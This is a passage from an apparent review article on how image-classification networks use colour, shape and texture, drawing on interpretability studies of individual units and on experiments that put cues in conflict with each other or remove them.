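Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the activations of the colour units, the w's are positive numbers, and b is a positive constant. Suppose b is 1 and every w is 2. On a grey patch the colour units are all at 0, so the detector outputs 1. If a patch of banana skin activates the yellow unit at 0.8, the sum is 1 − 1.6, which is negative, so the detector outputs 0. Enough red or blue would have the same effect. The circuit therefore roughly computes NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …).

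These weights confirm that the detector depends on colour, even though its visualisation is colourless. The survey suggests that such units help recognise black-and-white photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet classes than in others. If so, turning a test photograph grey both removes information and activates units that may count as evidence for the wrong class.

The small-circle detectors in the same layer combine tiny curves from the layer before. In a simplified version, four units respond to the top, right, bottom and left arcs of a circle:

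activation = max(0, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ − 1)

If each arc present contributes 1, a full circle gives 3, a half circle gives 1 and a single arc gives 0. The real units also respond moderately to incomplete shapes. They receive additional input from a primitive circle detector in the third layer, which the formula leaves out. The arcs consist of short edge segments at gradually changing angles, and *Curve Circuits*, a later article by members of the same group, similarly traces the larger curve detectors back to lines and edges.

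No term in this sum represents colour, so a yellow ring and a grey ring can produce the same activation if both differ equally in brightness from the background. The visualisation of such a unit may still contain some colour, because its inputs can respond slightly more to edges of one colour than another.

Work from neuroscience supports the view that these networks represent shape, at least locally. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network trained for image classification*, examined single units of a CNN as physiologists examine cells in the brain. Many units responded to a particular curvature of an object's boundary wherever it appeared in the image. Some cells in V4, an area of the visual cortex, respond similarly.

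### How colour helps to find outlines

The boundary detectors in the fifth layer respond where one object ends and another begins. They combine several cues, including edges and changes of colour, and the direction of a change has little effect on their response. This can result from the same kind of sum that makes edge detectors indifferent to which side is brighter. Let d now be the yellowness of the left side of a boundary minus that of the right. One colour-contrast unit responds when the left side is yellower, with output max(0, d), and another when the right side is yellower, with output max(0, −d). A boundary detector with equal positive weights for both receives an input proportional to |d|, which measures the size of the colour change but not which side was yellower.

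A yellow banana on a blue cloth therefore produces the same signal as a blue banana on a yellow cloth. The network uses colour to find the banana's outline, but this unit discards the colour itself. Other units can still pass it on.

Converting test images to grey can remove outlines as well as colour. If a red berry and the leaves around it are equally bright, most of the berry's outline disappears. A network may then fail to recognise the berry even if it never used the fact that berries are red. Colour also helps people find a jeep in a landscape, even though jeeps have no characteristic colour.

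*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes another cue for boundaries. Fifteen units in InceptionV1's fourth layer respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as when a hummingbird's feathers are in focus against a blurred background. The researchers tested them with artificial patterns, varying the angle of the boundary and how much finer one side was than the other. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle. Of the 20 units in the fifth layer with the strongest connections to these fifteen, eight help to detect boundaries. Their responses mostly don't depend on which side has the finer detail, just as they don't depend on the direction of a colour change.

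Visualisations of these fifteen units have bright green and magenta on the detailed side. Judging from the weights, this may be because the earlier units that supply the fine detail also respond slightly to those two colours. Someone who saw only the pictures could easily mistake the colours for the main thing the units detect.

The researchers found similar units about a third of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet50. Entezari and Bair (2019) had independently tested AlexNet with simple shapes that neuroscientists had shown to monkeys, and found units that respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas. This family of units is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one network or of how one group sorted them.

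### Colour and brightness in separate branches

The first two layers of AlexNet, an influential CNN published in 2012, are split into two branches that exchange no information until after the second layer. This split let its designers train the network on two graphics processors. During training, black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and colour filters in the other, although nothing in the design required it. The colour filters respond to broad patches and gradual changes, while the black-and-white filters respond to finer detail.

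Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that the same division appears whenever AlexNet is retrained, in other networks with a split first layer, and in networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. When they split the first layer of a small network into four branches, two became wholly or mostly black and white and two specialised in colour, with one finer and one coarser branch of each kind.

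They also looked for the division in networks without branches. They applied singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers, to the sizes of the weights between the first two layers of InceptionV1. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white units, which means that the two kinds tend to connect to different units in the next layer. The separation therefore seems to reflect how the network processes images rather than how its designers divided it.

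Similar clusters appear deeper in InceptionV1, whose later layers have four branches each. In the fourth layer, all nine units that distinguish black and white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the 256 channels. In the fifth, all 30 curve-related units are in a branch with 96 of the 480 channels. Voss and colleagues put the probability of these concentrations arising by chance at less than 1 in 10⁸ for the fourth layer and 1 in 10²⁰ for the fifth, assuming that the units were correctly sorted into families by hand. Both branches have larger filters than their neighbours, but filter size alone is a poor explanation because branches with the same filter size specialised in colour in one layer and in curves in the next.

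*Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (Flachot and Gegenfurtner, 2018) also reports that the early layers of AlexNet separate colour from brightness. Units in its higher layers respond less to colour on average. If a network processes fine outlines mostly with black-and-white filters, a visualisation of an outline-sensitive unit can be nearly colourless even when many other units respond to colour.

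### Lettering, page layout and fruit

No comparable survey covers InceptionV1 beyond the fifth layer, and activation atlases give the best overview of those later layers. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes distinct regions in the atlas of the eighth layer. Animal heads, fur and legs are on one side, next to ground and water. Many variations of text detectors are on the other side and support classes such as "menu", "web site" and "book jacket".

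A simple calculation shows why lettering identifies these classes better than colour does. Finding a cue multiplies the odds of a class by the proportion of that class's images that contain the cue, divided by the proportion of other images that do. If 20% of book jackets and 15% of all other photographs are mainly red, finding red multiplies the odds of "book jacket" by only about 1.3. If 90% of book jackets and 3% of other photographs show large lettering on a flat rectangle, finding it multiplies the odds by 30. These percentages are invented, but publishers do print jackets in every colour, and nearly all jackets have words on them.

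Menus, crossword puzzles and rulers all have small dark marks on a lighter background, so lettering alone can't separate them, but the marks are arranged differently. A menu has lines of words, often with a column of prices, while a crossword has a grid of squares and a ruler has evenly spaced strokes with numbers along one edge. Carter and colleagues saw text and pattern detectors in the seventh layer and concluded that the eleventh layer appears to use them to tell the three classes apart. They inferred this from the images in the atlas and did not test it, for example by rearranging the lines of a menu.

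The atlas images also do not show that the network can read. Its training labels identify the object, not the text written on it, so a unit that responds to rows of short strokes can be useful whatever they spell. In this sense, a text detector in InceptionV1 may be closer to a detector for a special texture than to a reader. This argument does not apply to CLIP, which was trained on captions.

Elsewhere in the eighth-layer atlas, round foods and fruit are organised mostly by colour, with areas that support "lemon", "orange" and "fig". Lemons and oranges have similar outlines and skin, but colour distinguishes them because nearly all ripe lemons are yellow and nearly all ripe oranges are orange. Book jackets vary too much in colour for it to help identify them. The network thus represents colour in the same layer as lettering, and the colours remain visible in the atlas even though it averages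 many activations and its settings tend to favour differences in brightness.

A single class can also draw on very different kinds of features. In the ninth layer, the evidence for "fireboat" comes from windows, crane-like structures and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the water helps to distinguish the two. In the eighth layer, sand and water are separate features that both support "sandbar", but by the twelfth layer the network has combined them into one. Features near the output correspond more closely to whole classes, and it is harder to tell which cue they respond to.

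The text region stands out because a person looking at a menu notices the words first, and because letters are easy to recognise even when distorted. A gradual change from yellow to orange is easier to miss. Atlas images can therefore mislead viewers about how much of a network responds to text, even if the settings have no effect.

### How many units respond to colour

Several groups have tried to count colour units with a fixed rule instead of sorting them by eye. Network Dissection, a method from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, compares the regions where a unit is most active with regions that people have labelled with a concept such as "red", "striped" or "sky". It scores the match by intersection over union (IoU):

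IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

In the first layer of AlexNet, 13 of 96 units reached the threshold of 0.04. Going by their labels, six of these responded to colours (three of them to red), six to textures and one to sky. Including matches below the threshold, ten of the 96 units had a colour as their best match.

The best of these scores was only 0.11, and the result depends on the list of concepts. An edge filter has no obvious match in the list, so the method tends to label it as a texture such as "chequered" or "lacelike", with a score of about 0.02. A filter for the contrast between blue and yellow also fits no single colour name. The survey of InceptionV1 mentions a unit in the fifth layer whose best match in Network Dissection was "cat", although it appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left.

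Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, ran colour and grey versions of the same photographs through AlexNet and a VGG network. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if its average activation changed significantly between the two versions. To find which hue activated a unit most, they ran plain images through the network, each in a different colour. Units in deeper layers were less sensitive to colour and more specific to particular classes.

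Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, measured the colours of dataset examples. For each unit in VGG-M, a CNN with five convolutional layers, they collected up to 100 image crops that activated it to at least 70% of its maximum. They averaged these crops, giving more weight to those with higher activations, and called the resulting image the neuron feature. If the crops have different colours, the neuron feature is greyish.

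They then plotted the colours of the neuron feature's pixels in a space with one axis for brightness and two for colour. The colour selectivity index is

α = (1/90) arccos[(b · v) / (‖b‖ ‖v‖)]

where b points along the brightness axis, v is the direction in which the pixel colours vary most, and the angle is in degrees. If the pixels differ only in brightness, the angle is 0 and so is the index. If they differ equally in brightness and in one colour direction, the angle is 45 degrees and the index is 0.5. If they differ only in colour, it is 1. The calculation gives more weight to pixels that are similar across the crops, so that a small but consistent patch of colour can still count.

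By this measure, 40% of the units in VGG-M's first layer were colour-selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper ones. The number of colour-selective units still rose, from roughly 38 in the first layer to 77 in the second and 100 in each of the other three, because the deeper layers are larger.

The index can be high even for a unit that doesn't respond to colour. Almost all photographs of ripe bananas are yellow, so a unit that responded only to the shape of a banana would have yellow dataset examples and a high index, even if it responded just as strongly to a grey banana. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by taking the 100 patches that activate a unit most and measuring how the activation changes when they are turned grey. By this measure, the share of colour-selective units in CLIP is a little lower than is usual in object classifiers.

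Units in the deeper layers often respond to colour and shape together. One unit in the fourth layer of VGG-M responds to red mushrooms, and labelling it as either a "colour" or a "shape" unit would be misleading because it may depend on both. Rafegas and Vanrell's *Color Representation in CNNs* describes a progression from single colours and colour edges in early stages to combinations of colour with parts of objects, such as a car's wheel, or with surroundings, such as a blue sky around an object.

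Training on object labels appears to be enough for a network to learn colour categories, groups of hues comparable to those that people call red or green. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports that a CNN trained on ImageNet can represent such categories.

### Vision transformers and sparse features

At first, the methods that worked for CNNs produced mostly noise for vision transformers. A common vision transformer, ViT-B/16, represents each image patch by 768 numbers, but one part of every layer temporarily expands them to 3,072. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) found that pictures of the units in this expanded part were much clearer. The researchers suggest that the network has to pack many concepts into the 768 numbers, so each number mixes several of them.

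In feature visualisations of 38 vision transformers, the features progressed from edges and textures in early layers to patterns, parts and finally whole objects, much as in CNNs. The visualisation of one unit in the fifth layer of ViT-B/16 resembled gravel. In the photograph that activated it most, of a lizard on a pebbly road, the unit was active on the gravel and inactive on the lizard. Its response was local even though every patch can exchange information with every other. Such differences between places largely disappeared only in the last layer, where a unit for shopping carts, for example, was active almost evenly across the image.

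Before each optimisation step, their procedure applies ColorShift, which multiplies the pixel values by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.7 and adds a random amount to each colour channel. A pattern therefore has to activate the unit in many colours, which the 2017 method does not require. ColorShift makes shapes and textures clearer, but the pictures may understate how much a unit depends on a specific colour.

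Ghiasi and colleagues also report that their transformers rely less on fine detail than CNNs do, and that units in transformers trained with CLIP's method respond to abstract themes such as music or death. Neither finding shows how much the transformers depend on colour.

Recent work looks for better building blocks than single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations, x, as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

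z = max(0, W₁(x − c) + b)

x̂ = W₂z + c

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of z are active. If one unit responds to both fur and lettering, the autoencoder may separate them into two features. It can also reveal features that the network spreads over many units. In InceptionV1's early layers, sparse autoencoders have found curve detectors missing from the well-studied family of curve units. A list of units therefore misses some features even for shape, the cue researchers have studied most closely in InceptionV1.

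*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that sparse features in vision transformers often correspond to textures and parts of objects. It also warns that the images that activate a feature most may not explain it if the feature depends on information spread across the whole image. This problem is probably worse for layout than for colour, because the patch where a feature is active may not contain the arrangement that activated it.

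*SALVE* (2025) found features strongly specific to one class in ViT-B/16, as in the CNN ResNet-18. Heat maps for two of them highlighted a church and an English springer spaniel. The maps show where the evidence is, but not whether the spaniel feature depends on the dog's outline, its wavy fur or its brown and white patches. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more cautiously treats such features as a source of hypotheses to test.

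The features may also not be stable. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained sparse autoencoders on many layers of vision transformers at many points in the transformers' training, and matched features that responded to the same images. Some features moved from one layer to another, mostly early in training and more often towards earlier layers. The researchers caution that a sparse feature may change when the autoencoder is retrained, may split into several related features, or may itself be a mixture. Counts of sparse features for colour and shape could therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as on the network.

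### From units to answers

A catalogue of units lists what a network represents, but the effect of a cue on the answer also depends on the weights and on the competing classes. Where the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum, the change in a score when a photograph turns grey is

Δs = Σ wᵢ [aᵢ(grey) − aᵢ(colour)]

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢ is its weight for that class. Even a large change in the score need not alter the top answer. Suppose that shape and texture give "lemon" and "orange" 8 points each and "crossword puzzle" 1 point, and that a yellow-sensitive unit adds 2 points to "lemon". Without that unit, lemon and orange are tied, but the crossword is still 7 points behind. The same unit is decisive for one comparison and irrelevant to the other.

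The number of colour-selective units in a network is a poor guide to how much its accuracy depends on colour. Only about a fifth of the units in VGG-M's deeper layers were colour-selective, but in a preliminary test by Rafegas and colleagues, its error rate on a set of ImageNet photographs rose from 27.5% in colour to 51.1% in grey. Its accuracy in grey was therefore 0.67 times its accuracy in colour, or 0.82 times when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. Examining the units alone cannot establish how much of this loss came from missing typical colours, from fainter outlines, or from testing a network on grey photographs after training it on colour ones.

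## Experiments that set cues against each other or remove them

The grey test of VGG-M changed the photographs but not the network. Researchers have done the same in larger experiments, either by setting two cues in conflict or by weakening one. The two approaches have led to opposite conclusions about whether CNNs trained on ImageNet depend mainly on texture.

### A cat with elephant skin

The claim that these networks are biased towards texture comes from a cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They began with 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were animals (cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants), vehicles (cars, trucks, boats, bicycles and aeroplanes) and household objects (chairs, bottles, clocks, knives, ovens and keyboards). They added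 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For animals these were typically patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no such surface pattern, so the "bottle texture" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

They merged the pictures by style transfer, a method from *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016). As in feature visualisation, a program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step, but here it pursues two targets. The image should produce activations in a CNN that match those of the object photograph, place by place. It should also produce the same Gram matrices as the texture photograph. A Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

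G(i, j) = Σ F(i, m) F(j, m)

Here F(i, m) is the activation of channel i at place m, and the sum runs over all places. Suppose one channel responds to grey and another to wrinkles, and both have activation 1 at the first and third of four places and 0 elsewhere. Their entry in the matrix is 2. It would also be 2 if both had activation 1 at the second and fourth places instead. The matrix therefore shows that grey and wrinkles occur together, but not where.

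Geirhos and colleagues made five images for each of the 256 pairings of an object category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The two categories matched in 80 images and conflicted in the other 1,200. Ten people saw the whole set. In each trial, a small square appeared for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200, then a noise pattern for another 200. The noise was meant to limit further visual processing and make the comparison with the networks fairer. People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture.

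Among answers that matched one of the two cues, the shares were:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three classes was a cat. The table leaves out answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

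Geirhos and colleagues had first tested people and networks on simpler pictures. Both recognised grey versions of the object photographs about as well as the colour ones. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. But the networks had seen only photographs in training, so they might have failed because drawings were unfamiliar rather than because they could not use shape. The researchers gave the cue-conflict result the most weight because style transfer produces images that are statistically closer to photographs.

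They also checked whether people's preference depended on the instructions. Ten new participants who were told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. Ten others were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still often chose the shape.

### Changing the balance

A network can reach high accuracy on ImageNet by examining small patches of each photograph separately, so training on ImageNet may do little to make it learn whole shapes. To encourage shape learning, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used for the test images, so that the result would not depend on a single method. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet50 chose shape over texture in 81% of conflicts, compared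 with 22% after training on the original photographs.

Repainting made small patches much less informative. A BagNet is a variant of ResNet50 that combines evidence from separate patches and cannot relate distant parts of the image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its top five answers included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones when it was trained and tested on those. An unrestricted ResNet50 trained on the repainted set reached 79.0% on that set, and 82.6% on ordinary photographs without further training on them. However, a painting's style includes its palette, so repainting also makes an object's usual colour a poor guide to its class. The shift from 22% to 81% may therefore reflect training that discouraged the use of colour as well as texture.

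Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference for texture comes from the training data rather than the design of CNNs. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that random changes to the training photographs, such as blurring, affected the preference more than the architecture did. Their work and *Shape or Texture* (Islam and colleagues, 2021) indicate that the inner layers carry information about both shape and texture. The preference arises mainly at the last stage, where the network turns activations into class scores. A network that classifies an image by its texture can therefore still contain curve and boundary detectors like those researchers have found in InceptionV1.

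*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on cue-conflict images and found that the wording of the prompt can shift their answers towards shape or towards texture without any retraining.

### Objections to the conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the experiment. The first is that the "texture" in the images includes other cues. A Gram matrix covers every channel in a layer, and some channels respond to colour or to small curves. The bottle texture contains whole bottles, and pieces of chair are still visible in one image, a boat with the texture of chairs. A network that classifies this image as a chair may therefore be using local shape or colour.

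Secondly, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A CNN uses evidence from the whole image, so if the object fills a quarter of the picture, the texture covers four times the area of the object. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. Thirty-two people still mostly chose the shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker than before. These images also lacked the contours inside the object, which should have made shape harder to use. The background may therefore account for part of the original result, but the two sets of images differ in too many ways to say how much.

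The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which could have encouraged them to match shapes, especially when they were unsure. The groups with special instructions used the same icons, so those controls do not rule out this effect. Burgert and colleagues used written names in one of their own experiments, but it contained no conflict images. Neither study measured how much the icons affected people's answers.

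Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in the conflict images. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. If people cannot tell what the texture is supposed to be, they prefer shape partly because it is easier to recognise.

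The scores also depend on which answers a model can choose from. When CNNs could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the choice to a small set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the share of shape answers is 4 / (4 + 21) = 16% with all classes and 20 / (20 + 30) = 40% with the restricted set. The share also doesn't measure how well a model recognises either cue, because a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same share as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

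Kim and colleagues therefore built a new test that shows the cues separately. It has 6,000 images from 20 groups of classes, half of them recognisable by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and half by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Instead of counting only first answers, they scored each cue by the position of the right class in the network's full ranking:

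sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r

where r is the rank of the right class and N the number of images. If the right class comes first, second and tenth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For ResNet50 it came to 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

The new value also depends on which classes the researchers picked to represent each cue, since clocks and brain coral are different classes. Because the images contain no conflict between cues, the test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, not which one prevails.

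The choice of test can also change conclusions about training. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet50 trained in different ways. On their images, blurring, added noise, mixing pairs of photographs and explicit training on shape all raised the preference for shape. Adversarial training, which makes a network resist tiny changes designed to fool it, had no significant effect. On the older images, adversarial training appeared to produce a strong shift towards shape, while explicit training on shape had no significant effect. But only three networks had explicit shape training, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

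### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed measuring reliance directly. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, without introducing a cue from another object.

To remove shape cues, they cut the image into square tiles and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide, which mostly leaves an eye or a wheel intact but destroys the object's outline, so they treated it as removing global shape. A six-by-six grid gives tiles about 37 pixels wide and breaks up many parts too, so they treated it as removing local shape. Shuffling also changes the arrangement of parts. Researchers have isolated the effect of arrangement more cleanly with visual anagrams.

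For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its neighbours:

new I(p) = Σ w(p, q) I(q) / Σ w(p, q)

w(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ₁²) · exp(−(I(p) − I(q))² / 2σ₂²)

I(p) is the brightness at pixel p, and the sums run over the pixels q in a small window around it. The first factor reduces the weight of distant pixels, and the second reduces the weight of pixels whose brightness differs from that of p. The window was 12 pixels wide, with σ₁ = 75 and σ₂ = 170. At these settings, distance hardly matters within the window. A neighbour that differs by 20 steps of brightness gets a weight of 0.99, and one that differs by 200 gets 0.50. The filter so averages out faint stripes in fur almost completely, but it also softens strong edges somewhat.

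To remove colour, they converted the image to grey. Of the three operations, this one affects the other cues least because it preserves the brightness pattern, although an outline between two equally bright colours disappears.

The test set had 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people each saw every photograph once, in one of five versions: original, large tiles, small tiles, filtered or grey. The timing was the same as in the cue-conflict experiment. People chose from an alphabetical grid of category names or pressed a button marked "not clear". The researchers showed the same images to twelve networks.

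Relative accuracy, with accuracy on the originals in the last column, was:

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.936 |

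The standard ResNet50 recognised 95.4% of the originals. Its relative accuracy of 0.276 on the images with small tiles therefore means it recognised 26.3% of them (0.276 × 95.4%). In an appendix, Burgert and colleagues label some of the same figures as plain accuracies. That reading is implausible, because people would then have recognised 99.9% of the grey photographs but only 96.9% of the colour ones.

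Removing local shape reduced accuracy the most, both for people and for all twelve networks. The standard ResNet50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it relies almost entirely on texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the network's answers in the cue-conflict experiment reflected local shape that had come along with the texture. After a modern training procedure, the same architecture kept more than twice as much of its accuracy under small tiles. CLIP came closest to the human figures when shape or texture was removed, but EfficientNet, a CNN, was slightly closer when colour was removed.

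### Colour in people and networks

People lost 0.1% of their accuracy on grey versions of the photographs. The twelve networks lost between 1.3% (EfficientNet) and 14.1% (MobileNetV3, a small CNN for mobile phones). On this test people relied on colour less than any of the networks did, contrary to the idea that humans use colour while models use other things.

The categories make such a result more likely. If they match those of the cue-conflict experiment, they include no fruit or vegetables, and things such as dogs, chairs and cars come in many colours. Tanaka and Presnell had found that colour does not speed up the naming of objects like these. Accuracy may also miss a small benefit of colour that would appear in response times. In Tanaka and Presnell's test, which included lemons and carrots, people's relative accuracy in grey was about 0.96. The comparison between people and networks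 is still fair for these photographs, but it cannot be extended to objects with a typical colour, such as bananas.

Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, without human participants. Small tiles reduced relative accuracy to an average of 0.24 per class, and the bilateral filter reduced it to 0.62. The network relied more on local shape than on colour in 94.2% of classes, more on local shape than on texture in 88.0%, and more on texture than on colour in 77.6%.

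The network depended unusually little on local shape to recognise corn, guacamole, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, among other classes. Most of these have a distinctive pattern or substance that survives shuffling. It relied unusually heavily on colour for sunglasses, swimsuits (the class "tank suit"), ladles, coffee pots, chains and gongs, which is more surprising because few of these have one typical colour. Perhaps shiny metal objects look more alike in grey photographs than in colour ones, or perhaps the network uses the colours of the objects' usual surroundings, but the class-level figures are not enough to test these explanations.

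When the researchers removed two of the three cues from everyday photographs, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and lost almost all their accuracy with only colour. So colour can help networks identify an everyday object when other cues are present, but it is rarely enough alone.

### Medical and satellite images

Networks for other kinds of image depend more on colour. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on five medical collections (tissue slides, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays) and five collections of satellite and aerial photographs. The collections have different numbers of classes, so guessing succeeds more often in some than in others. To allow for this, they rescaled the results:

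rescaled accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With four equally likely classes, chance is 25%. If accuracy falls from 85% to 55%, the rescaled value is (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.5, whereas the simple ratio is 55 / 85 ≈ 0.65.

Converting the images to grey greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical collections, but not on the chest X-rays, which were already grey. Pathologists and dermatologists also rely on colour, for example in stained tissue. Texture mattered moderately for tissue slides and blood cells, but little for retinas and skin lesions. The retina result is less reliable because the network classified only 57.5% of the original images correctly.

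Removing texture caused larger losses on satellite and aerial images than in the other two domains, and removing colour also caused noticeable losses. Shuffling tiles had less effect than it did on everyday photographs. A field or a residential area has no fixed outline, and a piece of it looks much like the whole. Tanaka and colleagues made the same exception in human vision, saying that surface matters more than shape for water and sand.

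The comparison between domains is not quite even, because the networks for everyday photographs had mostly been pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. When Burgert and colleagues trained photograph networks from random weights too, the networks became more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture. Starting the satellite networks from ImageNet weights reduced their performance losses from missing texture or colour by up to 20%. The overall pattern remained in both cases, so differences between the tasks probably explain most of it.

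### Problems with removing cues

Twenty participants are enough to establish the average differences between people and the standard ResNet50. The gap for grey photographs, for instance, was 0.075 with a margin of about 0.006. But only about four people saw each version of each photograph, which is too few to study individual images.

The choice of photographs is a greater concern. Most were those that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs tend to show their object clearly and may contain several cues that are each enough to identify it, so removing one cue may understate how much the network uses it. The selection could also exaggerate the gap between this network and people, because almost any change to the photographs a network is most confident about will reduce its confidence, and nobody selected photographs in a similar way for people.

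The scoring rule has a similar effect. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category had a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the highest-scoring category instead, the standard ResNet50's figure for grey rose from 0.924 to 0.944, and its figure for small tiles from 0.276 to 0.361.

Shuffling also adds something to the image. Wherever two tiles meet, a straight false edge appears. To measure the effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the strips along these boundaries, two pixels wide, from a shuffled image and laid them over the intact one. With an eight-by-eight grid, the results were:

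| | Boundaries only | Shuffled tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.554 | 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

They correctly concluded that false edges alone do not explain the damage, but the boundaries by themselves caused about half the loss in the standard ResNet50 and about two thirds in the version with modern training. The boundaries had little effect on ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN. The strips also interrupt real contours slightly, so not all of this loss comes from false edges. Even so, the figures for local shape partly measure how well a network tolerates a grid of lines.

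Finally, the operations differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues checked each one with simple image measurements, such as the amount of fine detail for texture and the similarity of edges for shape. Shuffling small tiles left 18% of the shape score and all of the texture score, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. A network might lose more from shuffling simply because shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

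Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They measured how far an operation blurs the distinctions between categories, using fixed measurements of colour and detail in different regions of the image instead of features from the networks under test. For each operation they calculated

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

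SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the index is 0.75. They then compared the accuracy that networks retained after blurring, which removes texture, with the accuracy they retained after a smooth warping of the image, which distorts shape, at similar values of the index. All five CNNs lost more from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

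This reverses the ranking of shape and texture, but the index may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also changed the operations, using warping instead of shuffled tiles and a Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter. At one ordinary setting of each, before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more from blurring than from warping. Warping adds no false edges and leaves many small parts recognisable. A Gaussian blur removes more edge information than the bilateral filter, so some of the "texture" loss may be a loss of local shape. The index also depends on the chosen measurements, and the researchers limit their conclusion to the operations, models and images they tested.

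Both studies rank colour low. In all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, turning the images grey did less damage than blurring or warping them. On grey images, the five CNNs kept an average of 91.5% of their accuracy and the five transformers 96.1%. However, greyscale has only one strength, and the researchers did not compare it with the other operations at equal values of their index. They therefore have not tested colour's low rank in the way they tested shape and texture.

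### Texture in networks and in human perception

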